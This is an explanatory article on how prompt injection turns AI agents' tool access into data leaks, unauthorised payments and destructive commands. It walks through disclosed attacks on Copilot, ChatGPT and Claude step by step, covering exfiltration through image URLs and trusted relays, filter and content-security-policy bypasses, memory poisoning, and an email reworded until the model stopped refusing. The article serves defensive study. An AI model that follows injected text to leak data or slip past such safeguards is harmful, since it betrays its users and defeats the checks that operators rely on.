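# Tool and action abuse by injected AI agents: data leaks through fetched URLs, unauthorised refunds and destructive commands

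## How text that an agent reads becomes an action it takes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is ordinary software that a developer has connected to the model so that it can, for example, search an inbox, open web pages, issue refunds or run commands on a computer. Agents now answer customers, write code and sort email, and much of what they read comes from people their users have never met.

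Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator (the company that runs the agent). The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits a similar mixing of trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). A successful injection makes a chatbot with no tools give a wrong or embarrassing answer, but it lets an attacker use an agent's tools. The resulting damage falls into three kinds: leaks of private data to a place the attacker can read, which security researchers call exfiltration; transactions that nobody authorised; and destructive commands that delete files or databases.

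### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. For that text to have any effect, a second program has to act on it, and the two take turns. The developer guides of two leading AI companies, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe the same cycle:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts.
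2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (its "arguments"), such as "fetch this address" or "send this payment".
3. Ordinary software executes the tool call. It fetches the page or sends the money.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

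All the harm happens in step 3, which doesn't involve a language model. The code that sends a payment, for example, receives an amount and an account number. Unless a developer has added a way to trace it, the request doesn't show which sentence led the model to produce it or who wrote that sentence.

The attacker gets in at step 4, when an email, a web page or a support ticket enters the conversation as the result of a tool call. In Anthropic's interface, that result travels in a user message, the same type that carries the user's own requests, inside a block labelled as tool output. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, which also holds the operator's instructions. By the second turn of the loop, the model's input contains the operator's rules, the tool descriptions, the user's request and text written by a stranger, one after another.

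He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper proposing a defence for agents, put the loop in symbols. At step t the model's input is

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, each A is an earlier action and each O is an observation, meaning whatever the tools returned. The next action is a sample from a probability distribution that the model computes from all of it: Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). An attacker who cannot touch T, the model or the surrounding software can still write part of one O. The distribution shifts, and a different action may come out. Nobody has to steal a password or break into a server.

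Each new turn also adds to the conversation without removing anything, so the model processes the injected text again before every later action. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. In tasks of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injected text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. The zero is almost automatic, since no call remains to corrupt after the last one, and the early and late groups probably contain different tasks. Still, the large drop between the first round and the second fits the paper's explanation that text arriving early has more chances to influence the agent.

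### Why models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Developers have largely solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input through separate slots so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives instructions and data alike as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

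A standard model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding of "delete" is identical whether the word comes from the user or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the difference from context. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, which marks it as data from the first layer. They then trained the altered models on ordinary instructions, with no attack examples.

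Building the distinction between instructions and data into a model's architecture helped, but it did not stop every attack. Zverev and colleagues measured separation by planting a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Models with the new architecture scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than conventional versions of the same models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These were small models without safety training, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about commercial products.

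Commercial developers mostly rely on labels that mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool text no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it had assigned to a piece of text. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 test attacks that tried to steal data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a label alone is weak protection, because attackers can make their text sound like a user's.

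Training has still greatly reduced the failure rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of test attacks hidden in content that agents process. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put the newer model's resistance to such attacks at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate was 2.0% after fifteen attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

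How reassuring these results are depends on the attacker. OpenAI's test attacks come from an automated system that the company trained to beat its models, and most criminals have nothing as good. But a 0.21% success rate is roughly one success in 480 attempts, and someone who can email thousands of inboxes gets thousands of attempts. These rates come from particular tests, so they can't be used to estimate the odds of a real breach. They are consistent with David C's view that developers can make injection rarer but may never eliminate it.

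### Direct and indirect injection

Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the person talking to the agent. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's assistant to ignore its refund rules, which harms the operator. Indirect injection is placed in content the agent reads while working. The victim is usually the user, who made a sensible request and may never see the injected text.

Models have tended to resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. In the August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks also require less of the attacker, who may only need to control a single page, document or search result that the agent is likely to open (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*).

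Some cases are hard to classify as injection. Suppose a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file that outsiders can edit. An outsider who adds an item doesn't need to trick the agent, because the user has let whoever edits the list decide what the agent does. The defence proposed by He and colleagues does not try to stop such cases. That is reasonable for a paper about injection, but the user could lose just as much money.

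### One email through the loop

Suppose an agent can read an inbox, fetch web pages and send payments. The user asks it to summarise the morning's email and pay the plumber's invoice, which is in one of the messages. The model returns a tool call to read the inbox. Software executes the call and returns twelve messages, including one from a stranger who has inserted a passage addressed to the assistant. All twelve are now in the conversation with the user's request when the model produces its next output.

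With a recent model, that output will usually be harmless, but sometimes it might be a call to the web-fetch tool, with an address on the attacker's server that contains a line from a private email. When the software requests the page, the attacker's server records the request, including the private line, even if no such page exists. The user's task didn't require the web, so the attacker has changed the agent's choice of tool, which He and colleagues call a control-flow attack.

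Or the output might be the payment the user asked for, in the right amount, but with the attacker's account number in place of the plumber's. The tool is correct and only an argument is wrong (a data-flow attack, in the same vocabulary). He and colleagues consider these attacks harder to defend against in general, because removing the tool would also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. A further difficulty in the payment example is that the plumber's account number legitimately arrives by email, so the model is supposed to copy it from text that an outsider wrote.

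Developers can avoid this by giving the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises them to have code supply any value the application already has. In its guide's example, a refund tool should have no field for the order number if the application has that number. OpenAI presents this as a way to lighten the model's load, but it also improves security, because an attacker cannot change a field that does not exist. In the plumber example, the software could look up the account among the user's saved payees.

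If the agent had a tool for running commands on a computer instead of a payment tool, the same loop could delete the user's files. Kashyap and colleagues note that such commands run with the agent's own privileges.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this situation the "confused deputy" problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

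Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority for someone who lacks it. The email agent fits this description closely because it has access to the user's bank account and the stranger does not.

Hardy's remedy carries over less well to language models. He wanted programs to hold capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that a program writing a user's output would use only that user's authority. This works when a program can keep track of whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot do this reliably. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes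 text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the example, the agent would lose access to the payment tool as soon as it read the stranger's email. This would make the agent much safer, but a person would have to step in before the plumber could be paid.

### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and lists more than a dozen affected products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could send private data out inside image addresses. The outward channel is easy to overlook because any tool that can make a web request provides one, even if it only loads images. Vendors fixed most of the listed flaws by blocking that channel, which prevents the theft even if the model still follows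 the injected text.

However, the trifecta explains only data theft, which is one of the three kinds of abuse. An attacker can make an agent send a payment or wipe a database without access to secrets or a way to get them out. The agent only has to read untrusted content and have a powerful tool. A team could break the trifecta by removing every outward channel from an agent and still leave it able to delete the company's records on a stranger's instructions. Willison also quotes a broader rule that covers these cases, from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger "any consequential actions".

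### Limiting and describing the damage

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with its access if an attacker steered it. David C suggests estimating it by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, reduces the blast radius before any attack begins. For example, an agent that only summarises email does not need a payment tool.

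When a task needs the dangerous tool, a developer can add an authorisation check between steps 2 and 3 of the loop. This check is ordinary software outside the model that permits or refuses a tool call before it runs. The simplest kind is an allowlist, which permits only a fixed list of destinations, recipients or commands. A list of saved payees would block the payment to the attacker's account even if the injected text had caused the model to request it. It would not block an inflated payment to the real plumber, and the web-fetch tool would need a separate list.

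Public cases of tool abuse also differ in how far they went. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works, often against a real product and with their own accounts as the victim. In an attempt, a real attacker tries it without known success. In a loss, the attack causes real harm, such as missing money or deleted data. A demonstration proves that text could lead the agent to take the action, but not that any criminal ever exploited this. Some cases classed as attempts may have been losses, because victims choose what to disclose.

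## Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data sent out inside image addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions by searching whatever the user has permission to open, including email, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Since January 2025, security researchers have found several ways to make it leak what it can read. The two best documented, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, send the data out inside the address of an image. Both are demonstrations, with no known victims.

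### How an image address carries data

The first part of a web address names a server, the computer that holds the website. The rest specifies what that server should send back. When someone searches a library's online catalogue for books about tides, for example, the address of the results page usually contains the word "tides", because the server needs it to run the search. Most servers also log the addresses that visitors request.

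That second part can contain any text. If an attacker owns the server, they can read the text in its log after the request arrives. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker's server receives the request. An address has room for a password, a subject line or a few paragraphs, but not a whole archive.

A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, whereas it requests a link's address only when the user clicks. Marketing companies have long used this to learn who opens their emails, by including a tiny picture with a different address for each recipient. An assistant whose answers can include pictures can therefore send data out, even if its developers never gave it a tool for browsing the web or sending mail.

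*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists images first among the exfiltration techniques that researchers have demonstrated. It also lists clickable links, tools that can write to public places, and covert channels, where the attacker learns a single bit from whether a tool ran.

An image leak also bypasses the tool-call step of the agent loop. The model returns a final answer, and the user's browser makes the harmful request while displaying it, so an authorisation check on tool calls would not catch the leak.

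### EchoLeak: discovery, repair and severity

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account, and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), sets out the steps in order. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, worked only from public material, ran no experiments and credit Aim Labs with the discovery, though some accounts credit it to them.

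The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems around it in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the repair was very slow for such a flaw, partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June 2025.

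GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rate the possible loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumes that an attacker could reach beyond the flawed component and make minor changes to data.

There is no known exploitation of the flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that it had not affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the public record. Microsoft was well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services, but its statement did not explain how it had checked. Ravia adds that most organisations using Copilot were probably exposed until the fix, because no setting their administrators could change would have prevented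 the attack.

Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, although the victim must still use Copilot. Gruss described Copilot as scanning the user's email in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, the email has no effect until the user asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it.

### The chain, link by link

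The attack begins with an email from outside the company that contains no attachment or malware. The email includes an instruction for the reader to put the most sensitive information available in a web address.

The email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The researchers wrote their email to match a range of everyday office questions. When an employee asked one of these, Copilot retrieved the outsider's text and put it in the same input as the company's own documents.

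Microsoft had a classifier, a separate model trained to spot injections, that should have stopped the email before it reached Copilot's main model. The classifier missed it because the text read like a request to a human employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. A more basic difficulty is that office email is full of legitimate requests to find documents and send them somewhere.

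The next safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could see them. However, the formatting language Copilot used has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the most common one. The researchers used a less common form to get a link past the filter, but data would leak only if the user clicked it.

They removed the need for a click by having Copilot produce an image instead. The image filter had the same gap, but this time the browser blocked the request to the attacker's server. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the servers the browser may load content from, and the attacker's server was not on it.

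The list was the last weakness. The version that Ravia published has about thirty different entries, many of which cover every address under a Microsoft domain. The researchers searched these trusted sites for a service that would fetch any address given to it. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation from the attacker. They then found one in Teams that did not require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the private data still in the address.

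The victim would have seen little wrong, perhaps a broken image. The email also included an instruction to its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left the email out of its answer.

### What would have broken each link

Reddy and Gujral match possible defences to the steps of the attack. The table gives one for each link, with its main drawback.

| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Main cost or weakness |
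|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves an outsider's email | Answer from internal sources only, unless the user asks for outside ones | Copilot misses relevant messages from clients and suppliers |
| The classifier misses the injection | Tag outside text and instruct the model to give it no authority | Models do not reliably respect tags |
| The filter misses a link | Permit only approved addresses, however the answer writes them | Users lose some useful links |
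| The browser loads an image automatically | Load only images that carry the application's own signature | Copilot cannot show other pictures |
| A trusted service relays the request | Keep services that fetch other people's addresses off the allowlist | Developers must know what every listed service can do |

This mapping is inferred, since nobody tested the controls against Copilot. The tagging row is the least convincing, because the EchoLeak email succeeded by sounding like an ordinary request, and work by Ye and colleagues suggests that labels protect poorly against such text.

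The controls on outgoing requests look stronger because they don't depend on how the model interprets the text. Reddy and Gujral expect only human approval and three of these controls to work against zero-click leaks in general: address allowlists, a strict content security policy and signed images. They are a little inconsistent about the first row of the table, because elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems correct for this attack.

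### Is this a new kind of flaw?

Ravia argues that EchoLeak deserves its own category, "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The category is meant to help engineers design specific defences. "Buffer overflow" was a useful name for a family of memory bugs, but engineers needed the narrower idea of a stack overflow before they could build a specific defence against it. A detector for scope violations might look for an outside email that refers to information beyond the email itself.

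Willison (2025) sees nothing new in the pattern and no need for the term, since the cause is the familiar mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison is surely right about the cause, because Ravia's own comparison, to a program without privileges borrowing those of another, is Hardy's confused deputy. But EchoLeak did go further than earlier attacks, which, according to Ravia, either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or tightly limited the data that could leak.

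The narrower category could still be useful for building detectors, but it would have helped less against the next major Copilot leak, which did not depend on Copilot retrieving an outsider's email.

### SearchLeak: one click, and a filter that ran too late

The security company Varonis discovered SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that searches a company's data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack that starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that block suspicious links would probably let it through.

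Copilot's search page accepts a query inside its address. Copilot treated that query as instructions, so anyone who could get an employee to click a link could write the employee's prompt. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line in the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard against this that converted Copilot's output to plain text so that the browser would not load any images in it. But the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot shows its answers piece by piece as the model writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared and sent the data out before the safeguard ran. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

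The content security policy was still an obstacle, but a trusted service again provided a way around it. The policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. When the browser contacted Bing, Bing's servers contacted the attacker's server.

Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot had not followed instructions in the link, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. If the filter had run in time, the browser would not have requested the image, and without Bing, the policy would have blocked the request. The demonstration extracted only a subject line, but subject lines often contain one-time security codes, which could help an attacker take over other accounts. The same method could in principle have reached anything the victim could open through Copilot,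 including meeting notes and salary files.

SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection. The attacker wrote the text, as in indirect injection, but it reached Copilot as the user's own request. Separating outside content from the user's instructions would not have helped, because Copilot already treated the attacker's words as the user's. A request to search the user's mailbox is also normal for Copilot Search. Asking the user to confirm any prompt that arrives through a link would have been a better safeguard at that stage, though it would add a second click to legitimately shared search links.

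Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, reports no exploitation. Microsoft had already fully fixed the flaw on its servers by then, so customers did not need to take any action. The advisory rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim has to click.

Reports disagree about the flaw's score in the National Vulnerability Database. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* gives it as 7.5, while The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that it matches Microsoft's 6.5. The database gives EchoLeak a 7.5, and both flaws have the same title in Microsoft's advisories, so someone may have confused the two.

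### More leaks in the same product

The Next Web reports that Varonis had already used SearchLeak's one-click technique against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft learned of that flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, but the technique still worked on the enterprise product. CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, followed in August 2026 and combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's long-term memory (TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). Microsoft also patched CoSnitch on its servers.

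On 3 December 2026, the Aim research team that discovered EchoLeak disclosed three more zero-click attacks, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team now works as Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks. Each attack starts with an email that the victim never opens but that Copilot retrieves during a legitimate request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data gets out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain what runs inside it, but the block failed.

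Microsoft patched the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no real attacks. The hackers in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) were the Cato researchers, although the article refers to a "campaign" that looks to steal data from victims.

The image path is the most telling of the three because the data again travelled through Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). Microsoft had closed SearchLeak by 4 June, so some route through Bing either remained open or reopened, and it was still open at least three months later. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

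### Microsoft's account of its defences

Microsoft set out its approach in July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but considers them unavailable for some jobs, such as detecting injections.

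Microsoft's defences fall into three groups, two of which aim to prevent and detect injection. For prevention, Microsoft writes cautious system prompts and uses Spotlighting, a technique that marks or transforms outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. For detection, it uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages and regularly updated. Almost all of these measures are probabilistic, meaning that they make a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out.

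The third group limits the harm from injections that succeed anyway. Companies can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft's software blocks known ways of getting data out, such as images and certain untrusted links. Some actions need a person's approval. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that successful injections will not harm customers, much as operating systems limit the damage from memory bugs that programmers failed to prevent. It likewise advises other organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable (Microsoft).

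This is a sensible design, and it matches the advice of outside experts such as David C. Microsoft says that when a researcher reports a leak, it looks beyond the specific flaw to the general class, "including variants". For example, it says that after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image leak, it blocked the technique itself and took similar steps against other ways of sending data out.

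### Fixing one path at a time

The later disclosures are hard to reconcile with that claim. Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image address and a trusted Microsoft service. SearchLeak used Bing, which was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier, in June 2025. A thorough search for variants of EchoLeak would have included testing whether each service on that list could fetch outside addresses. Microsoft runs a vast number of services and may have tried this but missed one, though outsiders were able to find it.

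Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft's attempts to block the attack failed because "AI is so unpredictable" and there is so much to defend. That explains why the injections worked, but the data got out because of ordinary software errors: the link filter overlooked a standard way of writing links, the plain-text conversion ran too late, and the allowlist included services that would contact anyone. Varonis makes the same point about SearchLeak, whose last two weaknesses are of types web developers have known about for years.

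Both attacks also show how little a deterministic defence can guarantee. The content security policy worked as written, and the browser contacted only servers on the list. But a listed server could relay the data elsewhere, so the policy couldn't guarantee customers where their data would end up. Varonis advises security teams to treat any listed site that fetches addresses on request as a possible leak, and to clean an assistant's output as the browser displays it instead of afterwards.

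Researchers announce the attacks that work and rarely the ones that fail, so the published cases can't show how often Microsoft's defences hold. Aim's team studied Copilot for about three months to find EchoLeak. Each attack also needed several weaknesses at once, which suggests that the layered defences make attacks harder. Microsoft closed every one of these paths, with no known loss to a customer.

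Even so, patching each path after a report leaves the defender dependent on researchers finding the next one before attackers do. The signed-image approach would be a more general repair. Copilot's page would load a picture only if the application had approved that exact address, so an address written by the model would fail whether it pointed to an attacker, Teams or Bing. That would close the image channel, but the saved-file and code routes in ReLeak and the links that agents open by themselves would need their own controls.

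Companies can meanwhile reduce the potential damage by limiting what Copilot may read. Labels can keep an acquisition plan or a salary file out of its answers if someone has applied them. They are less suited to the security codes in the SearchLeak demonstration, which arrive by email without warning and may expire within minutes.

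## ChatGPT and Claude: leaks through the links an agent chooses to open

In most of the Copilot attacks, private data left when the user's browser displayed an answer. ChatGPT and Claude can also open web pages themselves, using tools that run on the servers of their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an injection succeeds, the agent may request an address with private data in it before the user sees any answer. Both companies now restrict which addresses their agents may open, and researchers have found ways around the earlier restrictions. All the cases below are demonstrations.

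### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, uses an agent that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services so that it reads their private documents too. *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes how a single email could make this agent leak the contents of an inbox.

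The attack worked without the victim opening the email. In the demonstration, the user asked Deep Research to search the day's messages for anything about a new-employee process. The agent read a genuine personnel message containing someone's name and home address. It also read the attacker's message, which led it to put those details in a URL and request it from the attacker's server. Nothing on the user's screen showed that this had happened.

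The employer would not have seen the request either, because it went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. EchoLeak's request, by contrast, started in the victim's browser, where a company can log traffic. OpenAI limited the images in ChatGPT's answers to a set of known sites, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

The model recognised Radware's first, direct requests as malicious and refused them. In some later attempts, it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware kept revising the email until it worked every time in repeated tests, although the report does not give how many. Criminals can refine their emails too by practising on their own accounts, so the early refusals are only mildly reassuring.

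Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware advises companies to strip hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, and to monitor whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal. Radware, which sells protection for agents, considers monitoring the stronger defence.

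### ZombieAgent: information in the choice of address

OpenAI next barred ChatGPT from composing URLs. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as supplied and refused to add anything to it, even when told to. This blocked the ShadowLeak method, which depended on the model writing private details into the URL.

The ban also blocks some useful browsing. Many websites put a visitor's choices in the address, so an agent checking train times might need to add a station and a date to the URL. If it can't, it has to find an existing link to the right page or leave the last step to the user.

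Radware got around the restriction by supplying every address in advance. The malicious email contained addresses on the attacker's server, and ChatGPT opened some of them unchanged. The attacker could work out the private data by seeing which ones ChatGPT opened.

In information theory, if an agent can choose among N permitted addresses and an attacker can see which one it opens, the choice can carry up to log₂(N) bits. Two addresses allow one bit (log₂(2) = 1), which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an inbox contains any email from a certain bank. With 1,024 addresses the limit is 10 bits, slightly more than a computer normally uses to store one letter of English. A choice that the attacker could have predicted carries less than the limit.

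OpenAI's restriction was still useful. An address that the model composes can hold a whole sentence, so an attacker who has to rely on the agent's choice of links needs far more requests to steal the same amount, which takes longer and is easier to notice. But no such restriction can stop the leak entirely while the agent is free to browse, because browsing involves choosing which links to open. Capping the number of requests also helps because it limits how many choices an attacker can observe.

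ZombieAgent could also persist across conversations. Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory (the notes it keeps about a user between chats), and ChatGPT then leaked data in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected services such as Gmail, but Radware found the separation worked in only one direction. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. This harm needs no outgoing request, so restricting which addresses ChatGPT can open would not prevent it.

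Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later. OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, nearly twelve weeks after the report, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak. Radware announced its findings on 8 January 2026 and did not describe the fix.

### OpenAI's rule: only addresses already on the public web

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a different kind of rule, under which ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. A crawler follows links across the public web and indexes what it finds, as search engines do. OpenAI's crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in its index is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets.

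If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT either tries a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The rule covers images as well as pages.

The address in ShadowLeak would have failed this check because it contained details from a private email that no crawler could have read. ZombieAgent's addresses would probably have failed too, because Radware made them for the attack. OpenAI's post mentions neither case, and the December fix may or may not have been an early version of the rule. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. That caution is right, because an agent's choice of which public pages to open can still reveal private data.

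#### Why a list of trusted sites is weaker

OpenAI considered a simpler rule that would let the agent open links only to well-known websites. One problem is redirects, which are replies from a web server that send the visitor to another address. Websites often use them, for example when a page has moved, and browsing software usually follows them automatically.

If the safety check looks only at the first domain (the part of the address that names the site), a link that starts at a trusted domain will pass. The trusted site can then redirect the agent to the attacker's server, along with the private data, without anyone having broken into the trusted site. The Copilot attacks used Teams and Bing as relays to similar effect, but in those attacks the trusted service contacted the attacker, while here the agent's own software does.

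Developers can close this gap by checking every address in a chain of redirects. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record such a change on 20 October 2026 for Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents. An address reached by a redirect must now pass the customer's domain lists too.

Even then, a trusted domain may itself be able to receive stolen data. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes several examples:

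- Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could produce.
- The email assistant Superhuman trusted a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which stores whatever anyone submits. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.
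- The default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Google listed data leaks among the tool's known issues and said it was working on them.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker can also have an account. Willison's post does not mention a fix.

OpenAI's second objection to trusted lists is that people visit far more than a few famous websites. A strict list therefore produces frequent warnings, and users learn to click through them without reading. I expect OpenAI's own rule to have a milder version of this problem.

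The index may be missing harmless pages, such as one published this morning or a document shared only by link. The user then has to judge whether an unfamiliar address is safe. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

The rule is also meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through the address itself. OpenAI says the rule does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that it won't try to manipulate the user, or that it contains no harmful instructions. An agent could still open a well-known page, read an injection in its comments and then misuse another tool, such as email. OpenAI relies on model training, monitoring and its own test attacks to reduce those risks.

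### Claude's rule and the gap in it

When Anthropic released a web-fetch tool for developers in September 2025, it did not allow Claude to construct addresses. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, or earlier web searches and fetches. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so injected instructions can't override it.

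Willison tried the consumer Claude app that month and found that it also refused addresses Claude had composed. He thought this restriction was the most protective part of the design, but noted that many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into the user's message, which permits any address in that text. Anthropic's guide warned of "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

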